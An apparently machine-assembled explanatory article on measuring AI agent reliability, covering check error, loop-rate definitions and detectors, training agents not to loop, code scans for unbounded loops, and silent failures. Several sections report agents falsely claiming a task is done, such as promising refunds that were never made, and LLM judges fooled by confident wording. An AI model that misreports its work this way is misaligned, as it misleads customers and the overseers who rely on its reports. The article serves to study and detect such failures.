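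A team that knows $q_1$ and $q_0$ can solve the equation for θ, or adjust the pass mark as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes. But it has to estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ from human-graded runs, and for claims near 99% those estimates are rarely good enough. If the check wrongly fails three of 300 good runs, its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, a range wider than the 1% failure rate the team is trying to measure.

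Asking an LLM judge to rate the same item several times adds little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports one set of tests in which ten ratings of the same item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

A 99% agent has few failures, so people can read them all and correct any that the check got wrong. Wrong passes are harder to find. To claim that fewer than 1% of passes are wrong, a person has to read 299 randomly chosen passes and find no mistakes. Even then, if at least 99% of runs pass and at least 99% of those passes are correct, the results support a completion rate of only about 98%.

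### Requests and versions outside the test

The zero-failure rule applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur points out that if the requests on which a model fails hardly ever appear in the test, a result of zero failures is compatible with almost any failure rate in live use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Drawing test requests at random from a company's own logs avoids most of this problem, but the claim then covers only the period of those logs, because a new product or a change in the refund rules brings requests that the sample didn't contain.

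Counting successful live runs can overstate an agent's reliability when a person approves each action. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* argues that if the reviewer stops the bad actions, a clean record is evidence about the reviewer. The agent's failure rate without review could be much higher.

The claim also covers only the version of the agent that was tested. Bhardwaj describes a hypothetical agent that sends 93% of support tickets to the right place on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider updates the model without notice. Runs from before an update can't count towards the 299. At Bhardwaj's estimate of $5 to $15 for a complex run, repeating the test costs about $1,500 to $4,500. A drop from 93% to 71% would show clearly in 50 runs. A drop from 99% to 98% doubles the failure rate, but detecting it four times out of five takes about 1,800 runs of each version.

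## Measuring how often agents loop

A completion rate doesn't show how an agent reached its result. A run that passes after forty repeated lookups counts the same as one that passes after six useful calls, and a run that loops until it reaches the step limit counts as a failure, just like one that issues the wrong refund. The loop rate is the share of runs that contain a loop. It separates these cases, but it needs a stated rule for what counts as a loop.

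For a loop rate, a loop is a stretch in which an agent keeps calling tools without moving the task forward. The normal cycle of tool calls and results, which programmers often call "the agent loop", doesn't count. A program can't easily check whether a task has moved forward, so every detection rule measures something simpler, such as whether two calls are identical.

*AgentBench* (2023), a test of language models as agents, recorded "task limit exceeded" as one way for a run to end. According to *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), *AgentBench* found that agents exceeded the limit mainly because they repeated earlier content. In 2025, UC Berkeley researchers published MAST, a list of failure types in multi-agent systems. It includes step repetition, which *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes as redoing completed steps unnecessarily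 and "without new context". Agents that repeat steps can still succeed, however. When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to its own agents, step repetition appeared in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones.

### One run under different rules

Suppose a customer sends the shop a warranty claim with a photo of a broken toaster. A claims agent handles the request and can pass it to a repairs agent. Together they take 12 steps.

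| Step | Agent | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims | Find the order | Toaster, bought 14 months ago |
| 2 | Claims | Start a check of the photo | Job 88 started |
| 3 | Claims | Get status of job 88 | Running |
| 4 | Claims | Get status of job 88 | Running |
| 5 | Claims | Get status of job 88 | Running |
| 6 | Claims | Get status of job 88 | Finished: heating element broken |
| 7 | Claims | Search rules for "warranty period for toaster" | Article 12 |
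| 8 | Claims | Search rules for "warranty period for a toaster" | Article 12 |
| 9 | Claims | Search rules for "how long are toasters covered" | Article 12 |
| 10 | Claims | Hand over to repairs: "Please arrange a repair" | Accepted |
| 11 | Repairs | Hand over to claims: "Claim needs approval first" | Accepted |
| 12 | Claims | Hand over to repairs: "Please quote before I approve" | Accepted |

Steps 3 to 5 are ordinary waiting. The trouble starts at step 8, when the agent searches again for a rule it has already found, and continues as the two agents pass the claim back and forth. The rules that measure progress use five milestones: finding the order, checking the photo, finding the rule, deciding the claim and telling the customer.

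| Rule | Loop? | Steps that trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Same call and result as any earlier step | Yes | 4 and 5 |
| Same call and result four times in a row | No | |
| Same call three times in a row, whatever the result | Yes | 3 to 6 |
| Same call five times in a row, whatever the result | No | |
| Consecutive calls to one tool share over 75% of their words | Yes | 4, 5, 6 and 8 |
| Four steps without a milestone | Yes | 2 to 5, then 8 to 12 |
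| Five steps without a milestone | Yes | 8 to 12 |
| Run reaches a limit of 12 steps | Yes | 12 |
| Run reaches a limit of 30 steps | No | |

Chen and colleagues use the first rule. It classifies this run correctly but for the wrong reason, because both steps it flags are part of the wait for the photo check. A team that only counted looping runs wouldn't notice the mistake.

The second rule comes from *Agent Stuck Detector*, the documentation for a feature of the OpenHands coding agent. The feature also flags three identical errors, three messages in a row without progress, and two steps that alternate for six cycles. It compares actions by the agent's written thought as well as the tool and its arguments. An agent could therefore repeat a call indefinitely without a match if it worded its thought differently each time, such as "I'll check the job" and then "Let me check once more".

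Rules that ignore a call's result are simpler but raise more false alarms. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts cases where an agent makes the same call on three or more consecutive turns, and found them in 12.4% of one model's runs. Its example, an agent that typed "HEAD NORTH" three times, could be a loop or three moves across a map, and only the results would show which. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the harness sends the model a reminder after five identical calls in a row. Reading the next page of a long file doesn't count as a repeat, because the page position is one of the call's arguments.

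The best solution for slow jobs is a tool that returns only when the job has finished. Otherwise, the team can exempt from the rule any tool known to repeat harmlessly, as OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* allows. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts an action as repeated only if the agent's surroundings, such as its location and what it is carrying, are also the same. This avoids false alarms when something has changed, but it doesn't help with waiting, because nothing visible changes until the job is done.

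Reworded repeats are harder to catch. The similarity rule catches the second search because steps 7 and 8 share four of their five different words, or 80%, but it misses the third because steps 8 and 9 share none. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) compares meaning instead, by checking whether a group of steps repeats the purpose of the previous group with no observable progress. A language model can judge this, but it makes errors of its own. *CANDID* (2026) combines the two methods for agents that click on a screen. A simple rule treats clicks close together as the same action and looks for repeating patterns, and then a model checks the screenshot and recent steps to confirm the loop.

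Every rule that compares calls misses the handovers, because the agents write a new note each time. The handovers are also hard to see in separate logs, since the repairs agent's log contains one and the claims agent's log contains two with different wording. A shop can detect the loop by joining the logs and counting how often each claim passes between agents.

Progress rules catch both kinds of miss, but their results depend on how many steps are allowed without progress. With a limit of five steps, the rule flags the real trouble and not the wait, but with a limit of four it raises a false alarm at step 5. Progress rules also need a definition of progress for each kind of work. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) counts a coding agent as stalled if it rereads the same material without making an edit, which makes sense for a bug fix but not for a code review.

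A step limit catches any loop that lasts long enough, but it also catches slow, useful work. *WorldBench* (2026) counts an agent as stuck after five identical actions in a row, and separately records when it reaches the limit of 30 steps.

### How summarising an agent's history affects looping

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Google, measured exact repeats mainly on CodeGym, which turns coding problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. In one task, the agent counts clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds the next unvisited server and another marks a server as visited. In one run, the agent searched three times without marking the server it had found and got the same coordinates each time, so the second and third searches are looping actions.

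Long runs can produce more text than a model can take in, so agent software often replaces older steps with a summary. The researchers tested how this summarizing affects Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, on 300 tasks with at most 30 rounds each. They measured the history in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads.

| What the agent could see | Loop rate |
|---|---|
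| Its full history | 29.0% |
| A summary once the history passed 8,192 tokens | 51.0% |
| A summary once the history passed 4,096 tokens | 57.3% |
| A summary once the history passed 2,048 tokens | 64.7% |
| Only recent steps, with older ones cut off at 4,096 tokens | 65.3% |

The agent loops partly because it no longer has a record of what it has done. The researchers rebuilt 300 moments from these runs and sampled the agent's next action with and without the record of its latest completed call. It repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% of the time without it.

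Missing records can't fully explain the looping, because the agent looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history in view. With summaries, in 25.2% of runs the agent repeated a call that it could still see word for word. Adding an explicit list of past actions to the summary helped little or not at all, with loop rates between 52.0% and 62.7%.

The effect varies by model. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 44.0% of runs with its full history and 43.7% with summaries. On the same tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate rose 1.9-fold, from 33.1% with its full history to 61.9% with summaries. The researchers highlight a 2.9-fold rise for Gemini, but that figure compares all its full-history runs with only the summarised runs that were long enough to need a summary. Because Gemini's runs were short, they had to summarise its history at 1,400 tokens, and a product that summarises much later could have a very different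 loop rate.

### Looping and failure

Looping runs failed more often in all six models for which Chen and colleagues made the comparison. All six worked from summarised histories.

| Model | Looping runs that failed | Other runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4% | 12.8% |
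| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% |
| Average | 59.5% | 33.4% |

A looping Gemini 3.1 Pro run was about four times as likely to fail as one without a loop, so a loop is a useful warning, especially in a strong model. This doesn't establish that loops cause failures, because hard tasks take more steps and each extra step is another chance to repeat something. With summaries, 33% of Qwen3-8B's runs of six to ten steps contained a loop, compared with 69% of runs of 11 to 20 steps.

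The researchers also counted four other patterns in Qwen3-8B's runs. For runs in which the agent had its full history, the last column below gives the odds of failure with the pattern divided by the odds without it. A value above 1 means the pattern is more common in failed runs.

| Pattern | Runs with it, full history | Runs with it, summaries | Odds ratio for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same call, same result | 28.6% | 57.0% | 1.62 |
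| Same call, new result | 30.0% | 39.2% | 2.00 |
| Same tool, different arguments, with the same result or only a small edit | 75.7% | 77.9% | 0.68 |
| Different call, but a result the agent already has | 52.3% | 56.3% | 0.69 |
| Arguments that go from A to B and back to A | 3.3% | 3.4% | 3.10 |

With the full history, the "loop rate" of the same runs could be 3%, 29% or 76%, depending on which pattern counts as a loop. Near-repeats were more common in successful runs, so most were probably ordinary exploration, such as searching one row of a grid and then the next. This is a good reason to count only exact repeats by default, even though doing so misses reworded ones.

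The second row supports the argument about hard tasks. Repeated calls that return something new aren't wasted, yet runs with such calls had higher odds of failure than runs with exact loops. This is most likely because both kinds of repeat build up in long, difficult runs.

### Blocking repeats and training agents to avoid them

Blocking repeated calls can lower an agent's measured loop rate without stopping the agent from trying to repeat them. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that returned the earlier result with a warning instead of running the call again. With the blocker, Qwen3-8B proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without it. The success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.3%, and the average run used slightly more tokens. But the loop rate fell to 5.7% when the researchers counted only calls that ran, because the blocker stopped most repeats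 from running.

Blocking repeated calls can also break tasks that would otherwise work. In the toaster claim, every status check after the first would return "running", so the agent would never get the result of the finished photo check. Ending a run as soon as it seemed stuck was no better. Success fell to 21.7%, so some of those runs would evidently have recovered. OpenRouter warns that a model can keep retrying a blocked call if the software never stops the run. It also offers the option of passing the next turn to a stronger model.

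Chen and colleagues' method, also called DeLoop, changes the model itself. They collect runs in which the agent looped and later moved on. They pair each looping action with the first later action that is different and not a loop, then train the model to prefer that later action in the situation where it looped. Nobody has to label the runs, because the repeated calls are visible in the logs.

| Model, with summaries | Loop rate before and after | Success before and after | Steps per task before and after |
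|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.2 → 15.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

Qwen3-8B nearly stopped looping but completed hardly any more tasks, so a lower loop rate doesn't always mean a higher completion rate. It finished in about a third of the steps and used 47% fewer tokens. The other three models' success rates rose by 5.6 to 7.2 points, which at 14B and 32B recovered most of what they had lost through summarising. Presumably these three models could solve more of the tasks once they stopped wasting steps, while Qwen3-8B couldn't. The 14B result after training comes from a single run of each task, so a few of its points may be due to luck.

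In other versions of Qwen3-8B, the loop rate and the success rate did not improve together. Training only on examples from other kinds of task left the loop rate at 55.3% but raised success to 31.3%. A higher learning rate, which makes each training update larger, cut the loop rate to 0.7% but lowered success to 19.3%. That agent took only 1.6 steps per task, so it had little chance to repeat itself.

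Shorter runs explain only part of DeLoop's improvement. Among runs of six to ten steps, the loop rate fell from 33.2% to 13.1%, which is a smaller drop than the headline figures suggest but a fairer comparison. The researchers also tested a version with extra training data in four other environments. Its loop rate fell in all four, while success rose in two and fell in two.

### Infinite loops in the code

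Run logs contain only the loops that have already happened. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for loops that a program would allow. They define an infinite agentic loop as a path in the code that can repeatedly trigger model calls, tools or other agents without an effective limit. Such a loop is called infinite because it lacks that limit, though in practice it may end after two rounds because the model gives an acceptable answer.

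One of their examples is a planning program that prompts a model for a plan and tries to parse the answer. If parsing fails, the program discards the error and prompts the model again, with no limit on attempts, time or cost. Another is an NVIDIA sample assistant. If the model's answer is empty, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again. Each attempt lengthens the conversation, so each call costs more than the last.

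Hou and colleagues built a tool called IAL-Scan to find such paths without running the agent. It works in three stages:

1. It maps which parts of a program can trigger which others, including connections that agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, make behind the scenes.
2. It looks for cycles in that map that can repeat something costly or keep adding to the agent's history.
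3. It discards any cycle with an effective limit, and a language model filters out further false alarms.

The researchers scanned 6,549 Python projects from GitHub. The first two stages and the check for limits left 340 candidates, which the language model reduced to 74. Two of the researchers read the code for each and confirmed 68 infinite loops in 47 projects. The other six candidates had a limit that the scan hadn't recognised. Of the 68 loops, 17 were retries without a limit, 16 were repeated tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns.

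The 68 loops are a minimum, because the researchers found seven more that IAL-Scan had missed when they checked alerts from two other methods. When they repeated the filtering, IAL-Scan's language model kept 64 and then 60 of the 68. They confirmed the loops by reading code, so the study doesn't show how often any of these agents would loop in use.

A code scan can find a dangerous path before the first customer uses the agent, even if only a rare error triggers the path. Logs might not show the path for months, and an attacker could cause the error on purpose, for example with a document that makes a tool fail every time. But only logs show how often an agent loops and what the loops cost. Qwen3-8B looped in 57.3% of runs under a firm limit of 30 rounds, and IAL-Scan is designed to ignore cycles with an effective limit. Hou and colleagues also exclude cases in which an agent makes no progress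 for reasons that aren't visible in the code, such as the three searches for the same warranty rule.

### What a step limit has to cover

Most agent frameworks offer a step limit, but it helps only if it covers the whole loop. Suppose one agent can take at most ten steps to write a reply to a customer, and a second agent checks the reply and restarts the first if it isn't good enough. The step count resets with each restart, so nothing limits the number of attempts. After 50 rejections, the first agent could have taken 500 steps without exceeding its limit.

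The toaster claim could have the same problem. If the shop's software restarts the count whenever a claim changes hands, the two agents can pass it back and forth forever without reaching the 12-step limit. The shop needs to count steps across the whole claim, including every agent, retry and restart. Hou and colleagues also recommend time limits on retries and a maximum size for the stored conversation.

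A limit on total steps caps how much a looping run can waste, but the waste can still be large. If successful claims take at most 15 steps and the limit is 200, a looping run can waste 185 steps. To set a lower limit, the shop can start with a high percentile of the step counts from past successful runs, then check which useful runs that limit would have stopped.

### A detector for disorder

Khanal and colleagues propose a detector for what they call meltdown, when an agent's behavior becomes incoherent. They include looping over the same calls among its signs. The detector measures how varied the agent's last five tool calls were, using entropy:

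$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of those calls that used tool i. It reports a meltdown when H rises above 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier. Five calls can give only seven values.

| Last five calls | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| One tool, five times | 0 |
| Two tools, four times and once | 0.72 |
| Two tools, three times and twice | 0.97 |
| Three tools, three times, once and once | 1.37 |
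| Three tools, twice, twice and once | 1.52 |
| Four tools | 1.92 |
| Five tools | 2.32 |

The detector can therefore respond only when the agent has used at least four different tools in five calls. A tight loop uses one or two, so its entropy is below 1 and the detector can't catch it. Entropy in the toaster run never exceeds 1.37. A coding agent doing normal work might list a folder, read a file, edit it, run the tests and read another file. Those calls have an entropy of 1.92, and the detector would flag them if the previous five calls had been less varied.

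This probably explains a result that Khanal and colleagues call a paradox. On tasks that would take a person over two hours, two of the strongest models, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, had meltdown rates of 19% and 13%, while no other model exceeded 4%. The researchers suggest that strong models try ambitious plans that spiral out of control, for instance by calling one tool repeatedly with slightly different arguments. But repeating one tool lowers the entropy, because the formula doesn't count arguments. A simpler explanation is that better agents use a wider range of tools, which raises the entropy.

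Their software also stopped any run that made the same call with the same arguments three times within six steps. That rule is much closer to a loop detector, and it would have been useful to report its results alongside the meltdown rates. Flagging low entropy instead of high entropy wouldn't identify loops either, because an agent that reads five different files in a row also scores 0.

### What to report

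Reports of a loop rate should state how they define a loop, including how many repeats it requires, whether the results must match, and which tools are exempt. They should also give the number of looping actions alongside the share of looping runs, because a run counts as looping whether it repeats a lookup once or 25 times. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's looping runs with summaries averaged 6.5 looping actions each. Reporting rates separately for short and long runs prevents an agent from looking better just because it gives up sooner.

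For 1,000 of the shop's runs, a report might contain these invented figures:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Rule | Same call and result as an earlier step, with job-status checks exempt |
| Looping runs | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |
| Looping actions | 540, or 4.5 per looping run |
| Cost of looping actions | $10.80, at 2 cents each |
| Repeated refunds | 3, worth $135 |

The repeated refunds in the last row need a separate count because the exact-repeat rule would probably miss them. A second refund for the same kettle returns a new refund number, so the result differs and the call doesn't count as a loop. The shop has to search for refunds that match on order and item. In this example, the three repeated refunds cost over twelve times as much as the 540 looping actions.

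## Defining and measuring silent failures

A run is a silent failure if it failed and nobody received a sign that it had. The shop's three repeated refunds, for example, produced no error, and a customer who receives the money twice has little reason to complain. Whether a failure is silent depends on which recipients count: the agent, the software, the customer or the staff.

### Who finds out

The table lists five ways the kettle refund could fail, and where a sign of the failure appeared at the time.

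| What happened | Agent's tool results | Error log | Customer | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund tool returned an error, but the agent promised the money | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Refund tool answered "request received" and waited for a reason code; the agent promised the money | Partly | No | No | No |
| Order search ignored the date and returned an older kettle order, which the agent refunded | No | No | No | No |
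| Run stopped after the order search, with no message | No | No | Yes | No |
| Agent told the customer it couldn't make the refund | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The number of silent failures here is four if a team counts those missing from the error log, three if it counts those the customer doesn't know about, and five if it counts those no member of staff knows about. For a refund desk, the right test is usually whether the customer knows, because a customer who knows the refund failed can ask again. For an overnight job that no customer is waiting for, the test has to be whether staff know. A log entry is a useful sign only if it triggers an alert or somebody reads it.

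In the first two runs, the agent promised money that never came. A team can count such false claims of success by comparing the agent's final message with the outcome check. This comparison also catches the older kettle order, but a tool caused that failure by returning wrong data without an error, and the agent had no reason to doubt the data. The count leaves out the run that stopped, because the agent made no claim in it.

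### Three rates from one count

Laksh Advani of the University of Colorado studied false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. The main data are 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, from the public τ²-bench leaderboard. Of these, 8,146 passed the outcome check and 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failed runs, the agent's last message claimed success. That count gives three different rates.

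| Out of | Calculation | Rate | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 616 / 9,876 | 6.2% | How often a request ends in a false success |
| Failed runs | 616 / 1,730 | 35.6% | How often a failing agent claims success |
| Apparent successes | 616 / (8,146 + 616) | 7.0% | How often "done" is wrong |

Subtracting the last rate from 100% gives claim precision, the share of runs reported as done that are actually done. Here it is about 93%. This figure assumes every successful run ended with a claim of success, but some successful runs are correct refusals, so the true claim precision is probably a little lower.

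Advani's headline figures are shares of failed runs, which are a poor guide to whether an agent is getting better. Suppose the shop replaces its agent and compares 1,000 runs of each:

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 200 | 40 |
| False successes | 60 | 24 |
| Share of failed runs | 30% | 60% |
| Share of all runs | 6% | 2.4% |
| Share of apparent successes | 7.0% | 2.4% |

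The new agent misleads far fewer customers, but the share of failed runs that are silent has doubled, because the failures that disappeared were mostly ones the old agent admitted. The share of all runs that fail silently is the best measure of harm to customers. Claim precision is better for deciding whether to trust the agent when it reports that a task is done.

The pooled 6.2% also hides a large difference between kinds of work:

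| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, share of failed runs | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the database. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer operates a phone and can see whether it works. If the agent wrongly announces a repair, the customer is likely to reply that there is still no signal, and the conversation continues. Advani presents this only as a possible explanation, because τ²-bench has only one such domain, which produced just 15 false successes. If the explanation is right, the shop could get some of the same benefit by showing customers the refund's status before the conversation ends.

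The models also differed widely, with GPT-5.2 claiming success in 13% of its failed runs and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Qwen writes out its reasoning before it acts, but in its false successes it tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking that it had.

### Labels based on phrases

The outcome check identified the failed runs, and a program then searched each run's final message for phrases to decide which were false successes. "Successfully", "has been" and "all set" counted as claims of success, while "I cannot", "I'm sorry" and "shall I proceed" counted as signs of an honest failure. A run was classed as a false success if its message contained only claims of success, and as an honest failure if it contained only signs of one. Advani left the remaining 361 messages, which had both or neither, as ambiguous.

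Simple rules like these produce predictable errors. "The order has been delivered, so it can't be cancelled" would count as a false success, because it contains "has been" and none of the listed admissions. "I'm sorry for the trouble, your refund has been processed" would count as ambiguous, even if no refund existed.

Human reviewers checked 100 messages with each of the two main labels and agreed with 92 of the false-success labels and 91 of the honest-failure labels. This is good support for the labels, but the sample left out the ambiguous messages, which make up a fifth of the failed runs. If 92% of the 616 false-success labels are right and no ambiguous message is a false success, the share of failed runs that are false successes falls to 33%. If all 616 labels are right and every ambiguous message is a false success, the share rises to 56%. The telecom result still holds, since its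 share would be only 21% even if all its ambiguous messages were false successes.

Human review of the messages can't correct a wrong answer key. In the τ²-bench task with the $708 total, the agent gave the correct total but was marked as failed. If it had sent a message saying that the two bookings "have been cancelled", the run would have counted as a false success, even though everything in the message was true.

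### Older agents on AppWorld

To avoid relying on phrases, Advani also used AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. At the end of a task, the agent records either "success" or "fail" in a database, and separate tests check whether it did the work. The runs came from four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, in four kinds of agent software. Two kinds of software always recorded "success" when they finished, so Advani used only the other two. Those two recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of their 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status.

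That figure leaves out 1,042 runs in which the same two kinds of software recorded no status. Including them, and using the other denominators, gives a wide range of rates for the same 1,425 false successes:

| Out of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs with a recorded status | 1,425 / 1,879 | 75.8% |
| All failed runs, if every run without a status failed | 1,425 / 2,921 | 48.8% |
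| All runs | 1,425 / 3,510 | 40.6% |
| Runs recorded as successful | 1,425 / 2,014 | 70.8% |

Claim precision was therefore 29%. The models date from 2024, so this isn't an estimate for current agents, but it shows that false success isn't caused by the phrase rules.

Advani reports that false successes made up a larger share of failed runs on easier tasks, at 88.2% for the easiest level and 70.1% for the hardest. Agents usually fail easy tasks less often, so easy tasks could still produce fewer false successes per run.

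### Judges, classifiers and AUROC

A monitor for false success gives each run a suspicion score, and a common way to rate such a monitor is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{false}} > s_{\text{real}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{false}} = s_{\text{real}})$$

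Suppose a monitor scores two false successes at 0.9 and 0.4, and three real successes at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The false success has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one false and one real success, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Advani gave five LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) about 95 false successes and 105 real ones from τ²-bench, and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Each judge was tested with five prompts. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it didn't see the agent's final message. Some judges also received the full task specification, including the expected actions, and the best of those scored 0.63.

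The judges seem to have relied heavily on confident wording. They rated runs that ended with a claim of success as more complete than runs that ended with an admission of failure, whatever had happened. The best judge also did better without the final message, which fits this explanation. The best current models are newer than all five judges and may do better.

Much simpler programs did better than the judges. One counted the words and word pairs in each run's final message, gave more weight to unusual ones, and used labelled examples to learn which words and pairs go with false success. On tasks not in its training examples, this kind of classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85. A language model with 184 million parameters, trained for the same purpose, reached 0.83.

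The classifiers have an advantage because their labels came from phrase rules applied to the same final messages that the classifiers use as input. "Has been" and "successfully" were among the most useful features, and both are also in the rules. Advani tested for this by removing the 30 most useful features, which changed the AUROC by only 0.001, and by hiding the final message, which lowered it from 0.934 to 0.924. But in both tests the same tasks appeared in the training and test examples, so a classifier could do well by recognising tasks that most agents fail, without learning anything about false claims.

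The AppWorld comparison is much weaker evidence, although the gap between the best judge (0.54) and the best classifier (0.95) is larger. Every run in that test had failed, and the monitors had to distinguish runs recorded as "success" from those recorded as "fail". A perfect judge, asked whether the agent completed its task, would answer no every time and score 0.5. The classifier learned to predict the recorded status, which a team can look up.

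Advani also estimates what would happen if staff reviewed the most suspicious 10% of τ²-bench runs. The classifier would find 72% of the false successes and the best judge 13%. These two figures come from different mixes of runs. Multiplying the share of flagged runs by the share of flags that are right, and dividing by the share of false successes found, gives the proportion of false successes in the test:

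$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.50}{0.72} = 7\% \qquad\qquad \frac{0.10 \times 0.58}{0.13} = 45\%$$

The first figure is for the classifier and the second for the judge. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge would find only 22% of them in the top 10% of runs. The paper's claim that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes is therefore too strong. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of runs that are false successes, so it is a fairer comparison, and it still favours the classifier, at 0.83 against 0.64 for the judge.

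If 70 of 1,000 apparent successes were false, the classifier would flag 100 runs, of which 50 would be false successes and 50 false alarms. It would miss the other 20 false successes. It also has to learn each business's vocabulary. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored 0.66 to 0.70. The simplest version's score rose to between 0.79 and 0.83 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, but someone has to find those examples first.

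### Claim precision in computer-aided design

*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested agents that write code to build mechanical parts, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes. A program measured each finished part and compared it with the specification. Four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3.7 Max, attempted each of 13 tasks three times, for 156 runs per setup. In the simplest setup, the agent wrote the code once and couldn't run it.

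Only 22 of the 156 runs (14.1%) were silent failures, yet claim precision was just 64.1%, which means that more than a third of the claims were wrong. The figures are consistent because Rodrigues and colleagues define a silent failure narrowly. The run must produce a valid solid part, the agent must claim to be done, and the part must fail at least one check:

$$\text{silent failure rate} = P(\text{valid and claimed and failed}) \qquad \text{claim precision} = P(\text{passed} \mid \text{claimed})$$

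| Result of the run | Runs |
|---|---|
| Agent claimed "done", part correct | 98 |
| Agent claimed "done", valid part with an error | 22 |
| Agent claimed "done", no valid part | 33 |
| No claim | 3 |

Claim precision is 98 out of 153. The 33 claims without a valid part are also false, but the researchers count them as loud failures because an engineer who tries to open the part will notice the problem at once. That is reasonable if an engineer opens every part straight away. If the agent's "done" triggers an automatic order to a workshop, those 33 runs are silent failures too, and the silent failure rate rises to 55 of 156, or 35%.

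In another setup, the software ran the agent's code and returned the part's measurements, but not the required values or a verdict. The agent could not declare the task done until it had seen the measurements of its final version. Silent failures fell to 5 of 156, claim precision rose to 96.0%, and success rose from 64.1% to 77.6%.

Rodrigues and colleagues tested whether the measurements or the rule had made the difference by keeping the measurements but letting the agent claim success for code it hadn't yet measured. Silent failures rose from 5 to 14, and claim precision fell to 67.6%. The rise in silent failures could be chance (p = 0.056), but the fall in claim precision is far too large for that. The test ran three months after the main one for two of the four models, which makes the comparison less clean. The results still suggest that giving an agent a way to check its work does little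 unless the software requires the check before a claim.

A third setup divided the work between a planner, a coder and a checker, with the same model in all three roles. It had four silent failures and a claim precision of 95.5%, but it claimed success on only 57% of runs, compared with 81% for the agent that had to measure first. The checker held back 11 parts that were correct. An agent that never claims success has no silent failures under this definition, so reports should give the silent failure rate together with the share of runs in which the agent claimed success.

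The count also depends on what the outcome check measures. Regrading 519 earlier runs with stricter checks changed 18 verdicts from pass to fail and exposed 17 more silent failures. One of the failed parts was an 8 mm plate whose four holes were only 5 mm deep, because the old check had measured their width but not their depth. Checks also wrongly failed some parts, mainly a bracket whose specification had two reasonable readings. The bracket accounts for 13 of the 31 silent failures across the three setups. With it excluded, the rate still falls from 11.1% to 1.4% when the agent has to measure first. The 14.1% rate is a loose estimate because it comes from only 13 tasks, and its 95% interval runs from 5.8% to 24.4%.

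In one of the five silent failures that remained, DeepSeek V3.2 built a bushing, a kind of sleeve, with a hole half as long as it should be. The agent mentioned this in its final reply, then ended with "done" and a stated confidence of 60%. A program that checked only for "done" would miss the fault, although a person who read the whole reply would learn of it.

### Tools that return wrong data

An agent can also report a wrong result because it received a misleading response from an API, an interface through which programs request data from each other. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) defines a silent API failure as a response that reports success but doesn't answer the request. In the most common case the paper found, the request contains a slightly wrong filter name, and the API ignores the filter and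 counts all the records.

In a test of plausible mistakes on 15 public research APIs, 11 failed silently at least once. The most inflated count was 691 times too high. The test does not measure how often these APIs fail silently in ordinary use.

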